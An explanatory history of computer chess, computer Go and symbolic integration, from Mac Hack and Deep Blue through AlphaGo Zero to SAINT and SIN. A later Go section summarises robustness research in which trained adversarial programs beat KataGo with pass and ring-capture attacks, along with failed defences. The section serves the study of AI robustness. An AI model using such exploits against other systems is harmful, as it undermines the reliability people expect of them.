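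*The History of Computer Chess* quotes Bernstein as saying that the program played "a sort of respectable beginner's game", with an occasional remarkably good move. The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 was even more selective. It worked from a list of goals, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre, and each goal had its own procedure for proposing moves. Hubert Dreyfus wrote twice that it lost to a ten-year-old in 1960.

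More recent programs posed a problem for Dreyfus. At MIT, Richard Greenblatt, a good player himself, wrote a program called Mac Hack that was playing chess within a week. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he gave it fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of chess. It still searched selectively, but it considered more moves than Bernstein's program. *MacHack Attack* (Wall, 2008) reports that it examined 15 moves at each of the first two plies and 9 at each of the next two, and that a five-ply search could involve 127,575 lines.

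In January 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to play people in a regular tournament. It reached a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player, and won a trophy for class D, one of the lower amateur grades. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game. Earlier programs described as successful had played only a scaled-down version or parts of the game, or had played the whole game badly.

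Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert then arranged for him to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting anything. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, wrote that the program had "very roundly trounced" him, but Simon, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, remembered the game as "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". The program's tournament rating is much better evidence of its strength than a win over a weak player, and Bar-Hillel beat the same program easily.

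Papert's more important objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and never asked whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. A program could also combine exhaustive and selective search. Greenblatt could set Mac Hack to examine every legal move for the first few plies and only plausible ones after that. With faster computers, the exhaustive part could go deeper.

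### Why searching everything won

In the early 1970s, a group at Northwestern University wrote some of the strongest chess programs. Like Greenblatt, they used a plausible-move generator, but over the years they grew deeply dissatisfied with it. For Chess 4.0, in 1973, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them, although full-width search was "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Full-width search examines every legal move, as in Shannon's type A.

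Légal's mate, an opening trap from the eighteenth century, shows the problem with examining only selected moves. Black's bishop is attacking White's knight, and White's queen is behind the knight on the same diagonal, so Black can take the queen if the knight moves away. White captures a pawn with the knight anyway. If Black takes the queen, White gives check with a bishop, the black king has only one legal move, and White's other knight gives checkmate. If Black takes the knight instead, White's queen captures the bishop and White is a pawn ahead.

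Some queen sacrifices win only a pawn at first but force mate within five plies. A plausible-move generator that checks what each move leaves open to capture will score such a move as a loss of eight points on Shannon's scale and rank it near the bottom of the list. If the program keeps only the best seven or fifteen moves, it never examines the line, however much time it has. A full-width search finds the mate as soon as it reaches five plies, and it needs no special rules for sacrifices.

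A programmer could add a rule to keep every capture, but the next sacrifice might be a quiet move, and each new rule makes the list longer. The generator can't reliably pick out which bad-looking moves deserve a search without the results of that search. Small error rates also compound. If the generator keeps the right move 95% of the time, it keeps all the right moves in a six-ply line only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the time.

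Alpha-beta search also skips moves, but only after showing that they can't affect the choice. It made full-width search practical, but the early programmers had mostly missed it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, remarked that Turing, Shannon and Bernstein had not noticed it, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta reduces Shannon's billion positions to about 2 × 30³, or 54,000. This would have cut his imaginary computer's search time from 16 minutes to a twentieth of a second.

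Real programs can't order moves perfectly, but Chess 4.0 and its successors came closer by *iterative deepening*. The program searched one ply deep, then started again and searched two, then three, until its time ran out. The repetition adds little time because each search takes several times as long as the one before, and the program can order moves better by trying the best moves from one search first in the next. A *transposition table*, which Mac Hack had already used, also saves time by storing the values of positions the program has examined, so that it needn't repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

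The new programs kept half of Shannon's type B strategy. At the end of the full-width search, they played out captures until the position was quiet, a step called *quiescence search*. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was the most popular strategy until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

In August 1977, Chess 4.6 won the computer world championship in Toronto. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that the best programs could analyse up to a million variations per move and outplay their programmers, especially in complicated tactical positions. The programs were weaker at judging positions where nothing immediate was happening.

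### Building machines for chess

The next improvement came from hardware. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built Belle, a machine with special circuits for generating chess moves. Belle could search about 160,000 positions a second. It won the computer world championship in 1980, although rival programs contained more chess knowledge. In 1983 it became the first machine to earn a master's rating.

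Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a single-chip move generator based on the one in Belle, an earlier chess machine. He wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a Belle-class machine were about a thousand times faster. In 1988 his team's machine Deep Thought became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it convincingly the next year. Part of the team then moved to IBM, where they built Deep Blue.

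Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, give the speeds of the whole series.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000 to 2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4 to 7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million |

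Hsu got his thousandfold increase in about eleven years, partly from faster chips and partly from using hundreds of them. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the full machine got only about 8% of the ideal speedup from its processors in tactical positions, and about 12% in quiet ones.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

The 1997 version of Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few plies more and passed their positions to the chips. The chips usually searched the last four or five plies and then played out captures and some checks. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every line to an average depth of about 12 plies.

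Deep Blue searched some lines much further than others. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, a strong human player who had clearly looked deeper than the machine, and the team knew that Kasparov liked complicated attacks. So they designed the search to follow forcing moves, such as a check that leaves only one good reply. Extending the search after every such move would have made it endless. Instead, the program gave each side credit for forced moves along a line, often only a fraction of a ply (one player's move) at a time, and extended the line only when one side's credit passed two plies. For example, a side with 2.5 plies of credit got one extra ply, and one with 3.25 got two. In tests on a smaller version of the machine, a nominal 12-ply search could reach an estimated 40 plies on the most forcing lines. In exchange, the team accepted a full-width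 search that was about two plies shallower.

Each chip also contained the evaluation function, which recognised about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, and others depended on several pieces. A rook is usually more useful on a file without pawns in its way. But if the pawn in front of it can capture an enemy pawn, the file may soon open, so Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would get for being on an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

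The team set most of the weights by hand, as Chinook's programmers had done. An automatic method that learned from expert moves once showed that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, so the team raised them.

Grandmasters prepared an opening library of about 4,000 positions for Deep Blue. In positions outside the library, the program gave a bonus to moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 games. It also had endgame tables for all positions with up to five pieces, although these played no critical part against Kasparov.

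### The two matches with Kasparov

Deep Blue and Kasparov played two matches. Kasparov won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. The score was level after four games, and Kasparov won the last two.

For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and made each one faster. They considered the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, adding features to fix problems they had seen in the 1996 games and in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. After three draws, Kasparov lost the last game in only 19 moves.

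In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) compares the 200 million positions Deep Blue examined each second with about two for a human player, and admires the champions for holding out so long. The difference in speed clearly mattered, but Campbell and colleagues deny that any one factor explains the win. The 1997 machine was faster and evaluated positions better than the one that lost in 1996, so the two matches can't show how much each improvement contributed.

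Deep Blue's one-point win over Kasparov in a six-game match could not establish which was the better player. Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM retired the machine. Later matches between top players and other programs settled the question. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs in 2003. In 2005 the special-purpose machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½. The next year, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 while running on an ordinary personal computer and searching about 8 million positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue had.

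### Chess engines after Deep Blue

Programs could win while examining fewer positions because programmers had found safer ways to search selectively. In one of these, *null-move pruning*, the program lets the side to move pass, which is illegal in chess, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If that side still comes out far enough ahead, the position is almost certainly too good for the opponent to allow, and the program stops searching it. Programs also search moves low on their list less deeply, and search a move again to full depth if it does better than expected.

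These shortcuts partly resemble Shannon's type B strategy, but they rely on search results rather than a first impression of the move. A surprising sacrifice gets at least a shallow search, and a deeper one later if it shows promise. Deep Blue's designers left out null-move pruning because they found the early research unconvincing, but they later acknowledged that pruning might have improved their search significantly.

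The evaluation function changed later and more completely. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, had a hand-written one until 2020, when it began using a small neural network of a kind Yu Nasu had invented for shogi (Japanese chess). The network's inputs record where each piece stands in relation to a king. The first version had about 41,000 possible inputs, but only about 30 were active for each king at once. An ordinary move changes only a few of them, so the program updates the first and largest layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

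Stockfish's developers trained its first networks to predict the scores that its search produced. Samuel had used the same principle in checkers, though his program had sixteen weights and the network has millions. Later networks also learned from the games of a program trained by self-play. In 2023 the developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish still searches deeply, as chess programs did in the 1970s, but learning has replaced the human chess knowledge in its evaluation.

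In 2025, Stockfish was rated roughly 3,600 on lists for chess programs, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated about 2,840. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would be just over one point in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because programs now earn their ratings almost entirely against each other, but they are clearly stronger than humans. Top programs draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from unbalanced openings.

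All those draws suggest that chess is a draw with perfect play, but they don't prove it. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, roughly 10²⁴ times as many as checkers. Endgame tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, but the game starts with 32. Even if searching one position in five million were enough, as it was for checkers, a computer examining 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about three trillion years. A larger game might need a smaller fraction, but chess also lacks the compulsory captures that helped shrink the search in checkers.

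Nobody has solved chess even in the weakest sense. Shannon proved that White could at least draw if the rules allowed a player to pass. If White had a winning first move, he could play it. If not, he could pass, and Black would face the same position in mirror image, with no winning move either. But passing is illegal. Having to move is a disadvantage in some chess positions, and nobody has proved that the starting position isn't one of them.

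## Why did Go resist for decades and then fall quickly?

In 1998, the year after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, very strong Go players could still give programs a head start of 25 to 30 stones and win, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Eighteen years later, a program beat one of the best players in the world with no head start.

The rules of Go are simpler than those of chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player who fills the last empty intersection next to an enemy group captures it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores a point for every empty intersection they control and every stone they captured, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. The objective is as exact as checkmate, but programs lacked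 a way to tell who was winning before the end.

### The missing evaluation function

The usual explanation is the size of the game. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a typical length of 300 turns, compared with 57. Even with perfect move ordering, the same amount of alpha-beta search that looks twelve plies ahead in chess looks only about eight ahead in Go, but a stone can affect the result hundreds of moves later.

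But size can't be the whole explanation. On the smaller nine-by-nine board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. Coulom noted in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that chess methods had still failed to produce a program that could beat experienced players on that board, and he attributed much of the failure to position evaluation.

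A chess program can estimate fairly well who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are worth the same, both players have placed about equally many, and a good player will often give up several stones to gain a larger area elsewhere. Counting territory is not much better, because most borders are still open in the middle of the game and a player with less territory often has a stronger position to compensate. The program also has to determine which groups will eventually be captured, since the player who captures them gets the area they occupy. Gelly and colleagues judged that the best evaluation functions of this kind played at beginner level. Chess programs also search until the position becomes quiet, but Go programs could not do this because most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available.

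A program that divides the board into local fights, searches each one separately and adds up the results can misjudge the position because the fights interact. Suppose it counts two black groups as safe because each can survive an attack as long as Black answers it. If White has a move that attacks both at once, Black can answer only one threat and loses the other group. Some fights also depend on distant stones. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone near the far corner can decide whether the group escapes.

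### Thirty years of weak programs

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and improve towards 1 kyu, and stronger amateurs rank from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. The difference between two amateur ranks is the number of extra stones the weaker player needs for an even chance of winning. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan.

In 1968, while researching his 1970 dissertation, Albert Zobrist wrote what was probably the first program to play whole games of Go. It estimated territory with an "influence function", in which each stone adds to its owner's claim on the points around it. It could barely beat a beginner. In 1973 Jon Diamond, in London, wrote a program that was probably the first to use alpha-beta search in Go, and it played at about 20 to 25 kyu. Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox wrote a program that searched more selectively, looking only for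 ways to achieve particular goals in one part of the board. By 1978 it had beaten a 22-kyu player.

From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals. The top prize, for winning without a handicap, was worth over a million US dollars. The 1994 champion program, Go Intellect, lost all three games to young players despite a fifteen-stone handicap in its favor. When the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more.

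These programs were often weaker than their ranks suggested. One of the best, The Many Faces of Go, reached 6 kyu on a popular Go server, but the British Go Association notes that players who understood a program's weaknesses could give it a much larger handicap than other players could and still win. Faster processors hardly helped because the algorithms made poor use of the extra time.

### Evaluating a position by playing it out

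A different way to evaluate a position is to finish the game from there many times with random moves and count how often each side wins. These random games, or *playouts*, are played badly, but their final scores are easy to count, so the program never has to decide in advance which groups are doomed or how the local fights interact. Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that worked this way in 1993, but Coulom (2007) recalls in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that few researchers took it seriously.

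Estimating a winning rate to within about 0.01 takes around 10,000 playouts, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Random opponents also miss obvious replies, which makes some bad moves look good.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which Coulom introduced in 2006, deals with both problems by using the results of earlier playouts to guide later ones. The program starts with only the current position in its tree and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

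1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves, for each side in turn, until it leaves the stored tree.
2. **Playout.** It finishes the game with random or nearly random moves.
3. **Update.** It records the result at every stored position it passed through.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position of the playout to the tree.

The tree grows deepest along the lines that both sides would want to play. The difficulty is deciding what counts as promising, because a good move may have lost its first few playouts by bad luck. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a solution from the study of slot machines, where a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payouts. Their rule, UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

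$$\frac{W}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of playouts that began with the move, $W$ is how many of them the player won, $T$ is the total number of playouts from the position, and $C$ is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose that $C = 1$ and the program has divided 30 playouts among three moves.

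| Move | Wins / playouts | Winning rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 3 / 9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| C | 2 / 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |

The program tries C next, although A has won far more often. If C loses that playout, its total falls to 0.986 and the program returns to A. If C wins, the program keeps exploring it.

Early selective chess programs could discard a winning sacrifice for good, but UCT never permanently rules out a move. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that its chance of choosing a wrong move goes to zero as the number of playouts grows, though this can take a very long time. In their experiments on artificial game trees, UCT needed roughly $b^{d/2}$ playouts to find the right move reliably, about the same as alpha-beta. UCT's great advantage in Go was that it could start without an evaluation function.

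### From small boards to the full board

Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the nine-by-nine tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. It was still weaker than GNU Go, a conventional program, but it improved with more thinking time. In 100-game matches against GNU Go, it won 25% of its games with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the results only suggest a trend, but later programs confirmed it. From then on, faster hardware made Go programs stronger. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes about half the variation in Go programs' strength since 1990 to computing power.

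The full board was much harder. Crazy Stone ranked at about 10 kyu on the small board but only about 30 kyu on the full one, and in 2006 Coulom doubted that searching a whole large board was reasonable. A year later, the program reached 2 kyu on the full board after he had given it patterns learned from human games. These patterns made its playouts more realistic and determined which moves it examined first.

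MoGo, a French program, learned faster by sharing results between positions. In one example from Gelly and colleagues, the program has tried a black move immediately only once, and lost. But Black played the same move at some point in nine playouts and won seven, which suggests that the move is probably good. MoGo relied on shared results at first and gave them less weight as it gathered direct ones. The shared results worked so well that MoGo played best without any exploration bonus ($C = 0$).

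In 2009 the program Fuego beat a top professional, Zhou Junxun, in an even game on the nine-by-nine board. On the full board, professionals had to reduce the handicaps they gave programs.

| Year | Program | Professional it beat | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan (8 dan) | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori (4 dan) | 8, then 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki (9 dan) | 4 |
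| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui (European champion) | 0 |

The handicap games were mostly exhibitions, and the British Go Association is not sure how seriously the professionals took them. Matches without a handicap were a stricter test. In October 2015, Zen lost 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur. That same month, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0.

### How AlphaGo used neural networks

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, kept the tree search but guided it with two neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, January 2016) describes both networks, which take the board as a 19-by-19 image. The *policy network* gives each move a probability, and the *value network* estimates who will win.

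DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. A second copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and its games provided positions with known winners for training the value network. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. To select moves within the tree, it used a rule of roughly the form

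$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + N},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is its probability according to the policy network, and $c$ is a constant. Take the three moves from the earlier table, and suppose the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $c = 1$, the totals are 0.81 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.41 for C. UCT would have tried C next, but this rule continues with A. On a board with 200 legal moves, the program can ignore most of them until it has a reason to look at them.

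Silver and colleagues report that, even without look-ahead search, the networks played as well as tree-search programs that ran thousands of playouts per move. The full program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. Many people had expected a win over a professional to take at least another decade, and one scientist had suggested in 1997 that beating the best humans might take a century.

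Fan Hui was far from the strongest professional, so his defeat did not settle whether AlphaGo was superhuman. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. Around the start of 2017 it played anonymously online against top professionals and won all 60 games, though with short time limits. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

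### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. Its single network produced move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, both essentially random at first.

The program chose each move by tree search, using the network to guide it. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. After each game, the program therefore adjusted the network to match the search more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. For each position it reduced the error

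$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

where $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. A better network then led to a better search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. AlphaGo Zero used no random playouts, since the value estimate had become good enough to replace them.

Samuel's checkers program had also learned from its own look-ahead, but it only compared one estimate with another. AlphaGo Zero compared its estimates with the actual winner of each game, so it didn't need the fixed value for the pieces that Samuel used as a safeguard.

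After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days, it beat the version that had won the 60 online games by 89 to 11. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

### Can people still beat the best programs?

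By ordinary measures, these programs are far better than human players. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5135 Elo and the top human, Shin Jinseo, at 3800. If the two ratings were fully comparable, Shin could expect to win about one game in two thousand.

A Go program's rating reflects its results against the usual opponents, but an unusual opponent may do much better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play as AlphaZero had. The attacking program trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

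The first attack led KataGo to pass while it was behind under the computer scoring rules, which ended the game. It worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. So the team trained a second attacker against the restricted version. This one gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move before the capture.

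The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Even with ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker plays Go badly enough that ordinary amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Other players used the method against several other leading programs.

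In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker almost never won. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move, and it still won by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own ongoing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker, the attacker learned to beat the new KataGo, and so on. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each defence failed against a newly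 trained attacker.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
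| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with this rule.

The defences helped somewhat. The long-ring attack almost stopped working when KataGo searched more deeply, and training against any one fixed attack was effective and took little compute. But KataGo did not learn the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured, which a novice can understand after a short explanation. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely be tested on weaknesses it shares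 with its opponent.

KataGo is therefore superhuman against people who play normal Go, including the best professionals, but a person who knows the ring attack can beat it reliably. A complete solution would rule out such attacks, but Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far more than checkers.

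## How did symbolic integration become an algorithm?

Symbolic integration was mastered more completely than Go, and much sooner. Go programs became superhuman but can still lose to an amateur who knows the right trick. The first general program for symbolic integration, in 1961, worked at about the level of a good first-year student. By 1970 mathematicians had a procedure that, in principle, either finds a formula for the integral or proves that none exists.

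Integrating a function $f$ symbolically means finding an *antiderivative*, a formula $F$ whose derivative is $f$. Differentiation is mechanical because its rules for sums, products and nested functions cover every formula piece by piece. Integration has no such set of rules. For example, $e^x$ and $1/x$ both have simple antiderivatives, but their product, $e^x/x$, has none that can be written with ordinary functions.

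An answer is easy to check, however. Differentiating $x \sin x + \cos x$, for example, gives $\sin x + x\cos x - \sin x$, which is $x \cos x$, so $x \sin x + \cos x$ is an antiderivative of $x \cos x$. (Adding any constant gives another antiderivative, so the formulas below omit the constant.) A program can therefore guess answers and discard the wrong ones, which a chess program can't do when choosing a move.

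### SAINT and the tree of goals

*A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) described SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator), which Slagle wrote as a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky at MIT. According to MIT's lecture slides *The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, SAINT had 26 standard forms that it could integrate in one step. If a problem matched none of them, the program tried eight transformations that were always safe, such as splitting a sum into its terms. It then tried ten heuristic transformations, mostly substitutions, which often helped but could also fail.

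The most successful heuristic was *derivative divides*, which looks for a part of the integrand whose derivative is also a factor. In $x e^{x^2}$, the part $u = x^2$ has the derivative $2x$, so the problem becomes $\tfrac12\int e^u\,du$, and the answer is $\tfrac12 e^{x^2}$.

One of Slagle's harder examples was

$$\int \frac{x^4}{(1-x^2)^{5/2}}\,dx.$$

The substitution $y = \arcsin x$ turns this into the integral of $\sin^4 y/\cos^4 y$, and SAINT then had three ways to continue:

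- write the integrand as $\tan^4 y$;
- write it as $1/\cot^4 y$;
- substitute $t = \tan(y/2)$, which gives $\dfrac{32t^4}{(1+t^2)(1-t^2)^4}$.

SAINT kept these alternatives in a tree of goals. It needed to succeed with only one of them, but when it split a sum into terms, it had to integrate every term. To decide which goal to try next, it measured how deeply the functions in each integrand were nested. By this measure $x^2$ has depth 1, $e^{x^2}$ has depth 2 and $xe^{x^2}$ has depth 3. The third alternative above is nested much more deeply than the others, so SAINT could leave it until later.

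The first alternative works. With $z = \tan y$, the problem becomes

$$\int \frac{z^4}{1+z^2}\,dz = \int \left(z^2 - 1 + \frac{1}{1+z^2}\right)dz.$$

The first two terms are standard forms, and the substitution $w = \arctan z$ reduces the last one to $\int dw$. Undoing the substitutions gives

$$\arcsin x - \tan(\arcsin x) + \tfrac13\tan^3(\arcsin x).$$

The second alternative, substituting $z = \cot y$, was a dead end because it leads to $-1/(z^4(1+z^2))$, a ratio of polynomials, and SAINT had no general method for integrating those.

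Slagle tested SAINT on 86 problems. It solved 84, of which he had chosen 32 himself and taken 52 from MIT examinations. It took an average of 2.4 minutes per problem, with 1.8 seconds for $1/x$ and 18 minutes for the slowest. Its search seems to have been modest. According to figures in the MIT slides, it generated an average of 4.7 subgoals for each MIT problem and left fewer than one unused, although the slides describe it as relying on extensive search and backtracking.

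### SIN and the choice of method

Six years later, *Symbolic Integration* (Moses, 1967), by another of Minsky's students, described a program that hardly needed to search. Moses noted that Slagle had partly wanted to study general problem-solving methods. Moses wanted a powerful integrator that worked like a human expert, and he thought AI researchers had become too reluctant to give their programs detailed knowledge of a subject. His program, SIN, worked in three stages.

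In the first stage, the program tried the derivative-divides method, which solved 45 of Slagle's 86 problems in an average of 0.6 seconds. In the second, a routine named FORM looked for clues to which of eleven specialised methods would fit. If the integrand contained $\sin x$, for example, FORM called the method for trigonometric functions. That method first checked whether it applied. It did not apply to $e^x \sin x$, so FORM looked for another. FORM could also adjust a problem to suit a method, for instance by expanding $x(1+x)$ under a square root so that the program would recognise a quadratic.

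SIN's third stage held the slower, more general methods, and only two of the 86 problems needed it. One was $\cos\sqrt{x}$, which SAINT had failed to solve. Substituting $y = \sqrt{x}$ gives $2y\cos y$, which SIN then integrated by parts.

SIN could commit to one method partly because it had better tools for completing an integration. It used a package for integrating ratios of polynomials that a group at the MITRE Corporation had written in 1964, so it could have gotten past the dead end in Slagle's example. Moses ran SIN on all of Slagle's problems, and it solved every one.

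| Integrand | SAINT, seconds | SIN, seconds | Subgoals, SAINT | Subgoals, SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^4/(1-x^2)^{5/2}$ | 660 | 8.8 | 13 | 2 |
| $e^{6x}/(e^{4x}+1)$ | 510 | 7.9 | 10 | 1 |
| $\sec^2 t/(1+\sec^2 t-3\tan t)$ | 1,080 | 9.2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average time | 144 | 2.4 | | |

SIN's average time was 60 times shorter than SAINT's, but Moses warned that the comparison was deceptive. His computer was about 40% faster than Slagle's. He had also compiled SIN into machine code, whereas SAINT ran mostly through an interpreter. When he ran SIN through an interpreter, it was about 15 times slower. Together, these differences explain a factor of about 21, which leaves SIN about three times as fast. Both programs spent most of their time on routine algebra, and SIN was no quicker at that. Its advantage was that it usually chose the right method at once.

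Hubert Dreyfus had asked for tests of such programs against human professionals. The closest test in Moses's thesis used eleven integrals that Harold McIntosh, a physicist, had worked out with a table for a paper. SIN solved them all after Moses extended one method and added another, and its results exposed minor errors in McIntosh's answers. Eleven problems are too few to establish expert level. Maxima's *Symbolic Integration*, part of the documentation for a free computer algebra system, states that the integrators in all major systems still follow SIN's three-stage plan.

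### From heuristics to a decision procedure

If SIN's heuristics failed, the problem might be too hard for the program or might have no answer. To tell the difference, mathematicians had to say exactly which formulas count as answers. The usual choice is the *elementary functions*, which combine polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. They include the trigonometric functions and their inverses, because these can be written as exponentials and logarithms using complex numbers.

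In 1835 the French mathematician Joseph Liouville proved that an elementary antiderivative can have only one form:

$$\int f\,dx = v_0 + c_1\ln v_1 + \dots + c_n \ln v_n.$$

Here the $c_i$ are constants, and each $v_i$ uses only functions that already occur in $f$, though it may also include new constants such as $\sqrt2$. The only new functions the answer can contain are logarithms multiplied by constants.

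Differentiation rarely makes a function disappear. The derivative of $e^{x^2}$ still contains $e^{x^2}$, so an exponential that is missing from the integrand can't be needed in the answer. A logarithm can disappear, but only if its multiplier is constant. The derivative of $\ln v$ is $v'/v$, whereas the derivative of $x \ln v$ is $\ln v + xv'/v$, which still contains the logarithm.

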